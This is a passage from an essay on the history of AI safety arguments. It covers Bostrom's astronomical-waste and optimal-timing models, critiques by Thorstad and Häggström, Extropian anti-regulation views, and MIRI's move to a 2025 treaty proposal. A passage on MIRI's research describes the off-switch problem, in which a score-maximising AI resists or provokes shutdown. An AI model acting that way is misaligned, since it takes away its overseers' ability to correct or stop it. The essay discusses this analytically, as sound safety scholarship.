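The first premise is that value adds up across all possible people, including those who will exist only if we act in a certain way. Bostrom pointed out that one need not be a utilitarian to accept this. Someone who values friendship, character or self-expression reaches the same result, provided that more of it is better and that it counts equally whenever it happens. But many philosophers hold that it is good to make existing people happy and neutral to create new happy people. On that view, extinction harms only the people it kills, so the number of descendants who would have lived doesn't affect the size of the loss.

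Bostrom worked through that alternative in 2003. If nobody now alive will live to see space colonised, extinction would take an average of about 40 years from each of six billion people. He considered this loss roughly comparable to the harm from poverty, hunger and disease, so reducing the risk of extinction would be very important but would not outweigh everything else. If medicine or a singularity might keep some of us alive that long, the speed of technological progress matters as well as safety. He took this argument much further in a 2026 paper on people now alive.

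The argument also fails under ordinary discounting. Economists often reduce the value of future benefits by a fixed percentage for each year that passes. At just 1% a year, postponing the entire future by one year reduces its value by 1%, so raising the chance of success from 99% to 100% justifies a delay of only about one year. Bostrom wrote that the conclusion would hold under some discounting, but the rate would have to be tiny or fall towards zero over time.

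Settling other stars may turn out to be impossible. Nobody has tried, and we may know too little to see the obstacles. Other civilisations may also have got there first, though Peter (2007), in *Astronomical Waste*, a blog post recommending Bostrom's paper, thought that people who hadn't studied the question might overestimate the chance of this. Bostrom limited himself to one supercluster partly because more distant regions are more likely to be inhabited already. Even if we never leave Earth, his 2013 calculation still gives 10¹⁶ lives, so the premise that we can settle other stars affects the size of the number more than the direction of the argument.

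The last premise is that we can change the odds and that the change will last. Much of the recent dispute is about this premise.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that value adds up across all possible people. He argues that the calculations are still wrong, often by many orders of magnitude.

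One of his targets is Bostrom's one-millionth of a percentage point, which refers to the risk over the whole billion years, or ten million centuries. If humanity faces the same risk r in every century, it survives them all with probability (1 − r)^10,000,000. For that probability to reach one-millionth of a percentage point, or one in a hundred million, r has to fall below about two in a million. The longtermists Thorstad cites put the risk in this century at roughly 15 to 20%. The seemingly tiny change therefore requires a risk about a hundred thousand times smaller than they estimate for this century, in every century, including those we can do little about.

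He also argues that the calculations ignore background risk. People saved from one catastrophe remain exposed to all the others, so the future they gain is shorter than the calculations assume. If the risk is a constant r per century, humanity can expect to last about 1/r centuries, and cutting this century's risk by one percentage point adds 1% of that time.

| Risk in each later century | Expected length of the future | Worth of one percentage point less risk this century |
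|---|---|---|
| 20% | 500 years | 5 years |
| 1% | 10,000 years | 100 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 million years | 10,000 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 billion years | 10 million years |

Bostrom's figure of ten million years is in the bottom row. If the risk stays high forever, reducing it is worth less the higher it is, though pessimists might expect the opposite.

Thorstad applied this to a well-known estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who imagined spending $250 billion to make a biological catastrophe 1% less likely than it would have been. One of their three methods gave a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life saved. If the total risk is 20% per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the spending helps only in the present century, it rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

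In the same model, reducing AI risk is more cost-effective than reducing biological risk, because people who worry about AI think it accounts for much of the total risk. If half of the 20% risk comes from AI, and $250 billion again removes a hundredth of the AI risk for this century only, then saving a year of life costs about $50. But nobody knows whether $250 billion would have that effect, and if it removed half as much risk, the cost would double.

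His third complaint is that the calculations assume a large, steady population. Standard demographic models give a significant chance that the number of humans will fall well below the billion that Bostrom called conservative. This matters less if most future minds are digital, but then the calculation depends on how many of them someone chooses to create.

The main reply is that risk won't stay high. On the "time of perils" hypothesis, humanity is passing through a dangerous period, and if it survives, the risk will drop to a permanently low level. The benefits of surviving this period are then as large as Bostrom said. AI gives the hypothesis some support, since a superintelligence that served human interests might protect against later dangers. But it could also create new ones, and keeping the risk extremely low for ten million centuries would be difficult for any system.

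Defenders can add that we don't have to be confident in the hypothesis. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of the table's bottom row makes the percentage point worth 10,000 years in expectation, far more than the five years in the top row. The arithmetic is right, but the case then rests on a small probability of an enormous benefit, and Thorstad lists philosophers who reject choosing that way. Some readers also object to his title because, they say, he disputes forecasts of risk and population but finds no mistake in the morality. That seems fair, but it doesn't make the estimates more credible.

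Gleiberman objects to an earlier step in the argument. Following the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, she argues that Bostrom slides from "if this happens" to "we must prepare for it now", and leaves his critics to prove that it won't happen. Vast stakes do make this tempting, because any probability above zero seems to justify action. But people also prepare for many events they can't show to be likely, so the remedy is to argue about the probability, as Thorstad does.

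### What AI safety still takes from the argument

The calculation still has admirers. In March 2026 a LessWrong member reposted the passage on the size of the endowment under the title *Nick Bostrom how big is the cosmic endowment*. The member wrote that reading it in 2019 had helped them see that the long-term future is astronomically more important than anything that happens on Earth this millennium. One commenter said that this kind of essay was what originally made the site magnetic.

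Other commenters were less sure. One imagined a perfectly rational monk, a thousand years ago, who receives a true prophecy of the year 2000, and asked what he should do about it. The monk could hardly have planned our institutions, but he could have understood that nobody would be alive in 2000 if everybody died in 1000. The example is therefore a stronger argument against trying to steer the far future than against trying to ensure there is one. Another commenter doubted that digital minds would be enough like people to be counted in human lives. They might be nearly immortal or easily copied, or live in swarms where the individual hardly matters.

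Anyone who gives AI a substantial chance of killing everyone can justify work on reducing that risk without counting the 10⁵⁸ future lives. With about eight billion people alive, a reduction of Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point would save 80 of them in expectation, so a project that small looks worthwhile only if future generations are counted. A full percentage point would save 80 million. At a cost of $250 billion, that is about $3,100 a life, compared with the roughly $5,000 that Thorstad cites for malaria nets. If the same money bought only a tenth of a percentage point, each life would cost about $31,000, and the nets would be the better use of the money. The argument based on people now alive therefore requires AI risk to be fairly high and fairly cheap to reduce, whereas the argument based on future people can work with almost any numbers.

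The two cases also have different implications for a pause in AI development. Someone who counts all future people equally should accept a pause of decades for a very small gain in safety, while someone who counts only people alive today has to weigh that gain against how many of them would die waiting for medicines that AI might have discovered.

Some researchers now study the endowment itself. Forethought's research topics include how to allocate the resources of space, alongside its work on the intelligence explosion. A researcher concerned only with the eight billion people alive today would have little reason to prioritize that question.

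In public, AI safety advocates put the people now alive first. Yudkowsky and Soares titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A comment on the March 2026 repost may help explain why an advocate would choose this emphasis. The commenter wrote that the hardest part was explaining Bostrom's argument to outsiders, because the conclusion feels too large to take seriously.

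## Life extension and human enhancement as reasons to want safe AI

Putting living people first can be an argument for developing superintelligence quickly, though it usually sounds like an argument for caution. Longer life came first on More's list of Extropian aims. Anyone who hopes that a superintelligence will cure ageing has equally personal reasons to want one soon and to want one that won't kill them.

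In his working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to weigh those reasons against each other from a "person-affecting" view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. His 2003 argument also counted everyone who might exist later, and so justified enormous delays for a little more safety. In the 2026 paper he also leaves out what he calls "arcane" matters, such as simulated worlds, aliens and the moral status of digital minds.

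Some critics of AI development compare it to Russian roulette. Bostrom compares it instead to risky surgery for severe heart disease. The surgery may kill the patient at once, but the disease will kill them anyway, and success would bring many more years in better health. Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom answers that everyone will die without it too, and about 170,000 people already die every day.

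### The break-even risk

The simplest model compares launching a superintelligence today with never launching one. Let L0 be the number of years people can expect to live without it, L1 the number if the launch succeeds, and p the probability that the launch kills everyone immediately. Launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − p) × L1 > L0

which is the same as p < 1 − L0/L1.

Bostrom sets L0 at 40 years, since global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. For L1 he assumes medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. The break-even risk is then 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

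If the risk of death were 97%, people would live 42 more years on average, slightly more than the 40 they can expect now. But that average combines a 97% chance of dying today with a 3% chance of living for 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even risk would be 33%, or 67% if it also made life twice as good.

Bostrom also posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, where he said in the comments that he had picked the figure of 1,400 "somewhat arbitrarily", to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high. He added that it could be highly misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable" based on this model, though the paper's table of thresholds is headed "Acceptable AI-risk".

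### When waiting stops paying

In the next model, safety research reduces the risk by a fixed fraction each year while people go on dying. If the launch takes place after t years, the number of years people can expect to live is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t)) / m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p0·e^(−r·t)) / m1

Here m0 is the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40, and m1 is the rate after a successful one, 1/1,400. The risk today is p0, and r is the rate at which research reduces it. The first term covers the years people live while waiting. The second is the chance of surviving the wait, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by 1,400 years.

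The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r), where m0 and m1 are the annual death rates before and after launch, and r is the annual rate at which research reduces the risk. Suppose the risk is 20% and research removes a tenth of it each year. Another year of research would lower the risk by two percentage points, but one person in forty would die during that year and lose an 80% chance of a very long life. Averaged over everyone, that loss is also two percentage points, so waiting has almost no net benefit.

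| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

Bostrom's table gives 14.3 years where this one has 31.4, apparently a slip. A LessWrong reader caught it by recomputing the figure. Long waits generally make sense only when the risk starts high and research reduces it slowly but steadily. If research is fast, the danger soon passes, and if it is very slow, waiting gains little.

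The assumed death rate exaggerates the harm of waiting. An annual rate of one in forty gives the right average lifespan, but among eight billion people it means 200 million deaths a year. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 a day comes to about 62 million a year, because most people now alive won't die for decades. Putting that lower rate into his formula cuts the launch risk in the table's second row from 19% to about 6%. The eight-month wait becomes about eleven years, or somewhat less allowing for today's population growing older. Much of the simple model's case for launching quickly therefore comes from spreading deaths evenly over time.

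The same formula shows why people of different ages might disagree. Someone with a one-in-ten chance of dying each year should want a launch once the risk is down to 48%. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom assumes for the world after AI, so for now they lose almost nothing by waiting. Bostrom accepts that these interests conflict. He argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, so a policy giving extra weight to the worst off would move faster.

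The simple result becomes less extreme if people discount future years. At a rate of 3% a year, 1,400 years are worth about 33 years today and the ordinary 40 years are worth about 18, so the break-even risk drops from 97% to 44%.

People may also value each extra year less than the one before. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. He uses a standard formula in which the value of x years, after discounting and weighting for quality, is proportional to x^0.74. Doubling x multiplies its value by only 1.67, so the coin flip is a bad bet. But the formula still implies that people would accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining life, and many would surely refuse that too. With both adjustments, and life after AI twice as good, a starting risk of 50% that falls by a tenth each year calls for a wait of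 8.4 years, after which the launch still has about a 21% chance of killing everyone.

### Fast to capability, then a pause

Bostrom doubts that safety research will advance at a steady pace. For now, researchers can study only precursors to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term he deliberately defines loosely. Once they have an AGI system, they could test it in confinement and use its abilities to speed up their work. He therefore assumes rapid progress at that point, with the risk falling at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the following year, 5% or 10% for the next five years, and 2% after that.

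The first two stages together last 1.3 years and roughly halve the risk. Waiting longer gains much less, which is why so many of the pauses in Bostrom's results last exactly 1.3 years.

Reaching that point sooner can also be better. Suppose AGI is five years away, the extinction risk today is 50%, and research reduces it by 5% a year until AGI arrives. If nobody can speed things up, the best plan is to pause for 1.3 years after AGI arrives and launch with a risk of about 20%. If developers could instead have AGI immediately, the best plan is to do so, pause for the same 1.3 years and launch with a risk of about 26%. People would accept six more percentage points of extinction risk to get the benefits five years earlier. Bostrom uses the motto "swift to harbor, slow to berth" for this advice to reach AGI quickly and then pause before launching it.

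The advice depends on the size of the burst, which Bostrom assumed rather than measured. Yudkowsky and Soares expect lessons from safe systems to fail on the first dangerous one, so they would have little confidence in a year of hurried experiments on it.

A pause also has to be feasible. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he puts the current lead at a small number of months, much less than 1.3 years, so a pause that long would require rivals to stop too. He suggests that the United States and China might suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle. He worries more about open-ended bans, which could drive the work into secret or military programmes, let better chips and algorithms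 accumulate until progress resumed with a jump, or become permanent.

### Objections

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström names Bostrom as one of the biggest influences on his own thinking about AI and calls accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He thinks the narrow moral view lets Bostrom publish calculations that favour rushing and then say he was only exploring one perspective. Häggström points out that in one case the recommendation is to launch immediately at a 95% risk. That holds only if safety research achieves nothing, and with a 3% discount rate the recommendation changes to never launching.

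Häggström's complaint about consent is harder to answer. He argues that developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before they risk everyone's life, and he finds nothing about consent in Bostrom's paper. Surgeons ask for their patients' consent before operating. On LessWrong, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that Bostrom had left the decision to a utilitarian planner and ignored much of what people want, such as happy lives for their children or a world they can understand. Bostrom replied that one can analyse the consequences of a choice without settling who ought to make it. That is true, but the consequences also depend on what people want, and Häggström suspects that most would reject even a 1% risk, though he has no survey to support that guess.

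Kulveit also predicted that people would treat a narrow calculation as a general case for acceleration, which Bostrom conceded was plausible. A February 2026 Marginal Revolution post, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, introduced the paper by quoting its abstract. The surgery comparison comes first in the quoted abstract, and the person-affecting view gets half a sentence.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called it "deeply sociopathic" to base decisions for society on a view in which extinction is acceptable as long as the living are content. He added that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have bet everything on very slim chances of immortality. Bostrom had already told Kulveit that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, though it might be one part of a more plausible view. He told Habryka that the person-affecting view is closer to how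 governments behave than the view in his own earlier papers. Habryka pointed to climate policy and nuclear waste, where governments plan for people not yet born. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on people alive today and often leave debts to later generations.

Both of them could be right, because someone can care much less about future people than about living ones and still care enough to change how long they would wait before launch. Another LessWrong reader tested this by rerunning the simple model with people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the wait grows from eight months to eleven years. Life expectancy drops from 1,120 years to about 1,000, and the risk at launch drops from about 19% to 6%.

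Other readers questioned the model's two outcomes, a long life for everyone or a quick death for everyone. Whoever controls a superintelligence might hold everyone else in permanent servitude, which could be worse than death. The benefits might also go to very few people. If only 3,000 billionaires lived for 1,400 years, average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours.

### Other routes to the same goals

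Life extension is a reason to hurry towards AI only if nothing else would deliver it in time. Bostrom agrees that a breakthrough against ageing would change his advice. If people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching AGI, since most of us could expect to live to see it. One critic complained that he models the pace of safety research in great detail but never estimates the probability of such a breakthrough, which his main results in effect put at zero.

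Cryonics, the Extropians' insurance against dying too early, similarly weakens the case for haste. Someone whose brain could be preserved until a safe superintelligence exists would lose much less from a delay. Bostrom sees at least a somewhat decent chance that existing preservation methods work. But hardly anyone uses them, so he has more hope for longevity medicine, which people would accept more easily.

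Yudkowsky has called transhumanism a simplified humanism. He reasoned that if it is good to save a child's life, it is also good to save someone who is 95 or 150, or any other age. He now wants governments to halt AI. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, yet seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. In his paraphrase, they want "a crack team of genetically engineered supergeniuses" to help the world through the transition. This is an opponent's wording, but Bostrom cites a supplement to their book titled "Why would making humans smarter help?"

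This plan is attractive because an enhanced person would start with a human brain and human feelings, and a failed attempt would not kill everyone. But it would be slow. If engineered children took 25 years to be born, grow up and train as researchers, about 1.5 billion people would die in the meantime at 170,000 deaths a day, roughly a fifth of those now alive. On the person-affecting view, if the risk from launching today is 20%, the delay is worthwhile only if the new researchers get it below about 1%. If the risk today is 95%, they need only get it below about 94%. Two people who both want to abolish ageing can therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether to wait because they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

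Many of those who oppose rushing AI development still present themselves as supporters of technology. Häggström thinks the prospects for radical life extension "do look excellent" if someone builds an aligned superintelligence. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Habryka expected that without AGI, people would quickly develop safer technologies that made humanity much better at governing itself. Other readers wanted to raise human intelligence first, or to build AI tools that improve human reasoning without acting on their own. Amodei, whose company develops the systems he warns about, published an essay on how AI might produce a century of scientific progress in a decade before writing one on its risks.

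This group is small and self-selected, and its hopes are far from universal. One LessWrong reader observed that many people, religious or not, regard the pursuit of immortality as hubris and might dislike a transhumanist future almost as much as extinction. Bostrom suspects that people who see little value in life beyond seventy are thinking of illness and loneliness. He cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study shows that very old people value the time they have left, but it doesn't show that they would want to live another thousand years.

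If life extension had no value, L1 would equal L0 in the model, and the break-even risk would be zero unless superintelligence made life better. If superintelligence made life twice as good, the break-even risk would be 50%.

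## From building Friendly AI to asking for a treaty

Yudkowsky now wants governments to halt AI, almost the opposite of what he wanted in 2001. Back then he thought that a ban was impossible, that a failed attempt at one would increase the danger, and that a small group of programmers should build a safe superintelligence before anyone built an unsafe one. Most people on the Extropians list would have found his distrust of regulation familiar.

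### Spontaneous order and the Proactionary Principle

The fifth of More's Extropian Principles was spontaneous order, meaning order that arises without a planner, as in biological evolution or a market. In the version he posted to the list in July 1996, he argued that market prices carry more information than any group of experts could gather, and that Extropians were therefore "skeptical of political solutions". He rejected coercion even for the good of the whole. He was especially hostile to states that decide for people which experiments on themselves are safe enough to try.

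More applied this to the environment too. He told the Ottawa Citizen (1995) that private ownership of the air would deal with ecological worries. He added that Extropians had a selfish reason to look after the planet, since they expected to live a long time and to come back to it from space.

In August 1996 members of the list argued about whether governments count as "spontaneous orders". Max More said that governments can result from spontaneous ordering without being examples of it, and he doubted that the random circumstances and false beliefs behind powerful states were spontaneous ordering. Peter McCluskey was puzzled, because he saw nothing in either that was inconsistent with the idea. Four days later More announced that he would drop the principle of spontaneous order. He wrote that it confused people and might suggest that Extropians liked every spontaneous order. He planned to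 replace it with "self-ownership" but eventually chose "open society".

In *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0*, More (1998) treated law and government as means to happiness and progress, and favoured whatever laws kept a society open and improving. This left more room for the state than market anarchism did. Both versions of the principles favour "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", but neither makes anyone responsible for ensuring that developers are careful.

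More's fullest treatment of regulation was an attack on the precautionary principle, which appears in several forms in environmental treaties. The principle holds that people should guard against a possible harm even before science has established the cause. One strong version, from 1999, puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to do the risky thing. In February 2004, according to Fight Aging!'s *The Proactionary Principle* (2004), the Extropy Institute held a summit to look for an alternative. More's own *The Proactionary Principle* put the burden on those who want to restrict innovation, because he considered the freedom to innovate valuable.

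Max More complained that users of the precautionary principle count the harm a technology might do and ignore the harm of going without it. If people had applied it widely in the past, he wrote, there would be no chlorinated water, electricity or X-rays. He wanted decision makers to count the benefits they would give up, to deal with proven dangers before hypothetical ones, and to consider restrictions only when the possible harm is both severe and reasonably probable. A later edition of *The Proactionary Principle* adds that decision makers should set a trigger for reconsidering the decision. More didn't rule out regulatory agencies, but wrote that they should use his principle "if involved".

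The principle's implications for superintelligence are unclear. Max More ranks human life above other things and irreversible harm above temporary harm, which favours strict limits on anything that could cause extinction. But he also ranks immediate threats above distant ones and more certain threats above less certain ones, and nobody has shown that a superintelligence would kill everyone. Someone who puts the risk at one in 10,000 and someone who puts it at one in two could both follow his rules and disagree completely about what to do.

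### The case against regulation in 2001

In April 2001 Yudkowsky sent the Extropians a draft of a nearly book-length plan for a benevolent AI and asked for comments. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), published two months later, included a chapter on policy. He considered regulation, a ban and what he called selective support, and rejected the first two.

He objected to regulation mainly because he did not believe anyone could write a law that would guarantee a Friendly AI and whose requirements a court could check objectively. An inspector might confirm that a program has a certain feature, but not that its programmers understood the reason for it. He compared this to a law requiring programmers to write modular code, which is code divided into self-contained parts. Programmers who didn't understand the concept would write code that only looked modular.

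He also expected politicians to choose the wrong rules. Most proposals he had heard were for commands that an AI could never override, which he considered useless because an AI that wanted to be rid of its benevolence was already a failure. He thought a committee of distinguished scientists would do little better. He preferred to trust the most advanced projects because they would probably have the brightest researchers.

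Yudkowsky was harsher about "relinquishment", the proposal by Bill Joy, a founder of Sun Microsystems, that humanity give up its most dangerous technologies. Joy had written that "we" must do this, and Yudkowsky answered that humanity was not united. Even if the United States and most other countries banned AI, he argued, computers would keep getting faster. Eventually a country that ignored the ban could build an AI, then a faction could, and then a lone hacker in a basement. He suggested that anyone who claimed they could halt progress in computing should first get every country to give up nuclear weapons, as a test case.

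Yudkowsky also thought delay was dangerous in itself. He argued that more computing power reduces the skill needed to build an AI, because brute force can replace understanding, but doesn't reduce the skill needed to make the AI Friendly. The longer humanity waited, the less competent a person could be and still build one. He predicted that Friendliness would take less than a tenth as much programming as the rest of the AI, so a careful project wouldn't fall far behind a careless one, but this would stop being true once computing power was abundant. He thought humanity might then survive ten leading projects, but not a hundred.

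He illustrated the appeal of a ban with invented numbers. People who find every existential risk equally unacceptable may prefer a 5% chance of avoiding all risk and a 95% chance of facing a 90% risk to the certainty of facing a 20% risk. Yet the first option carries a total risk of 85.5%. With these numbers, a ban would need about a 78% chance of success to be better than going ahead.

That left selective support, which meant picking a technology one liked and trying to speed it up. It needed no political majority, and every additional supporter helped. Most of Yudkowsky's reasons were practical, but one was close to More's politics. He wrote that "I have a bright idea, so give me power over others" tends not to work as a social process, because it breaks down as soon as a second person tries it.

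He was much less worried about giving power to a machine. He thought a Friendly AI would probably become a "Sysop", an operating system for the solar system that would stop people from harming one another and otherwise leave them alone. Everyone then alive might get one six-billionth of the solar system. The AI would predict the consequences and decide whether to do any of this. The plan included property rights that a libertarian could like, but it was also a world government, with no elections and nowhere to emigrate.

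### Leaving politics to the machine

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) tried to define what such a machine should aim for. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his *volition*, because Fred would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was. The AI would work out humanity's volition in a similar way, by estimating what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and would act where those wishes agreed.

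The AI would weigh how strong and clear people's preferences were, not just count them, so a weak and confused preference of 60% of humanity could lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. It would also take more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to predict, the AI would stop safely. Yudkowsky had second thoughts about these rules before he finished the essay, and wrote that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005. He was surer that the first program should only be a starting point. Humanity's volition might replace it with a different AI, a constitution or a legislative procedure, or shut it down.

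Yudkowsky left nearly every political question for the AI to settle after its launch. He compared people who argued about an AI's goals to revolutionaries who sit in cafés writing constitutions for governments they will never run. He thought the urgent task was to solve the technical problems "before anyone else throws something together". In a sincere attempt at fairness, he insisted that the programmers deserved no larger vote than anyone else. But he admitted that they would still choose the starting point, and the people whose wishes the AI would extrapolate would have had no say in whether to launch it.

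Arbital's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* recommends the idea only to people who are extremely confident that they can align an AI on complicated targets, and nobody has that confidence today.

The institute changed its official purpose in 2007, according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It later stopped trying to build advanced AI and worked instead on the safety problems that such an AI would raise. Burden and colleagues say it isn't clear exactly when the institute made this change.

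From 2013, the organization, now called MIRI, concentrated on mathematics. Edge's *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky* mentions one aim, a "reflective decision theory" that would describe how an agent can rewrite its own code and keep the same preferences. MIRI's researchers also studied how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved.

An off switch proved hard to specify. Suppose an AI tries to get the highest possible score and people can shut it down with a button. The AI has a reason to stop them from pressing the button if shutdown scores lower than carrying on, and a reason to make them press it if shutdown scores higher. Programmers could make the AI indifferent to being shut down, but Burden and colleagues explain that it would then have an incentive to take large risks and force a shutdown unless the outcome was very good. They credit the analysis to Soares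 and colleagues.

Mathematicians could do this work on a blackboard, and no government could have done much with the results. In 2018 the institute decided to keep most of its research private by default, in case publishing it helped someone build a dangerous AI. At the end of 2020 it announced that the main line of research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed.

### Did governance come late?

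AI governance means the laws, institutions, standards and agreements that steer AI development, and the study of them. AI safety was late to put staff and money into governance, but its ideas on the subject came earlier than people often say.

In his 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom called for a framework for international action. He argued that reducing such risks benefits every country, so each will be tempted to leave the work to others. He wrote that national sovereignty was no excuse for failing to act against a major existential risk, and that a powerful state or coalition might sometimes have to act pre-emptively without waiting for consensus. These proposals differed greatly from the Extropian Principles, though Bostrom published them in a transhumanist journal.

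In the early 2000s, Bostrom and Yudkowsky both considered holding AI back and decided against it. Bostrom's 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* concluded that building superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, would probably minimise the total risk, because it could then help people deal with nanotechnology and other dangers. Yudkowsky had made nearly the same argument in 2001.

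Dedicated work on AI governance began more than a decade after Bostrom's 2002 call. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 funding for Bostrom's Oxford institute included $1.5 million for a joint centre with Cambridge on AI strategy and policy. The political scientist Allan Dafoe built up a governance programme at the Oxford institute in 2017 and 2018 and published its research agenda in August 2018.

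Burden and colleagues also place the growth of the field after *Superintelligence*. They attribute this growth partly to the search for policies that might help with misaligned AI, such as norms against publishing dangerous models. Researchers had also accepted that some catastrophes would not begin with a technical error. People might misuse an AI that worked perfectly, or AI might make nuclear war more likely by improving the sensors that find hidden weapons.

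Lack of money explains some of the delay, since the Oxford institute had little to spare before 2015. In 2005 it was also hard to say what a government should regulate, because nobody had a system worth regulating. But neither reason explains why people who expected extinction put so little effort into asking others to stop.

Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, published an essay in December 2022 called *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She had the impression that people worried about extinction had usually dismissed or ignored the option of slowing AI down. Her explanations included extreme pessimism about coordination, friendships with people who build AI, and a feeling that opposing any technology makes someone a crank. She thought the pessimism was mistaken because societies had held back nuclear power, human cloning and a good deal of medical research, often despite large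 potential profits and sometimes for poor reasons.

Grace also objected to the word "we". Her colleagues would say that if "we" slowed down, the other side would win, and she asked who "we" meant, since an alignment researcher in Berkeley isn't the United States government. In 2001, Yudkowsky had made the same complaint about Joy's "we" to argue that nobody could stop AI. Grace used it to argue that people with no power over the race were reasoning as if they were competing in it.

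### The reversal

ChatGPT had come out three weeks before Grace's essay, and the subject was soon in the newspapers. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter in which it asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not. Bengio, Russell and Musk signed the letter, but no leading laboratory stopped.

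Yudkowsky did not sign, because he thought the letter asked for too little. In an article for TIME that month, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He wanted states to track every advanced AI chip sold, and to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The proposed airstrikes shocked many readers. His reasoning resembles Bostrom's 2002 reasoning about pre-emptive action, though Bostrom wrote for a small journal and did not name a target.

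In January 2024 MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that the institute would put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its leaders no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time unless governments stopped the AI race. After the events of 2023, they also thought officials and the public might listen. The institute set up a technical governance team the same year.

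The change looks less strange in light of Yudkowsky's 2001 example, which compared a gamble on a ban with a safer alternative that carried a 20% risk. On those numbers, a ban was worth trying only if it had more than about a 78% chance of working. By 2022 he no longer believed there was a safer alternative. If going ahead carries a 95% risk and a failed ban raises it to 99%, a ban is worth trying if it has more than about a 4% chance of working. Someone can therefore come to support a ban without changing their mind about governments, but a reader who puts the risk of going ahead at 10% has no reason to follow.

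The technology had changed as well. In 2001 Yudkowsky imagined a clever program that might run on ordinary computers. The systems that arrived later needed tens of thousands of specialised chips, which very few companies can make, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. It is much easier to inspect these data centres than to find one person writing a program at home.

### The draft agreement of 2025

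In November 2025, the governance team published its proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It calls for a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would halt dangerous progress in AI until development can continue without risk of catastrophe. People could keep using today's safe applications. Much of the text concerns verification because the parties don't trust one another.

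The draft's main limit is on the computation used in training. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ceiling lies between common estimates for OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020 (about 3 × 10²³), and GPT-4 (about 2 × 10²⁵). Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be in a facility that inspectors can monitor.

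A limit on computation would not stay effective for long by itself. If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling each year, after three years a training run at the limit would achieve what now takes 27 times as much computation, slightly more than GPT-4 is estimated to have used. The draft therefore also bans research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.

Yudkowsky's objections of 2001 are a good test of the plan.

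| Objection in 2001 | Answer in the 2025 draft | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No law can be checkable and also guarantee a Friendly AI | Measure chips and computation, and certify no AI as Friendly | Someone must eventually decide when it is safe to resume |
| A ban leaves the field to countries that don't comply | The two leading countries run the coalition and check each other | Both have to want it |
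| Faster computers bring AI within reach of a lone hacker | Track the chips and stop the research | Research is much harder to observe than a data centre |

The plan departs furthest from the Extropians in banning research. Max More wrote in 1998 that the coercive suppression of bad ideas is more dangerous than the ideas themselves. Under the draft treaty, governments would suppress ideas about AI because they would work. If the research continued, governments would have to keep lowering the ceiling on computing power and inspect ever smaller collections of chips.

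Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. They offer the agreement as a direction for research and policy.

### Making an exception for AI

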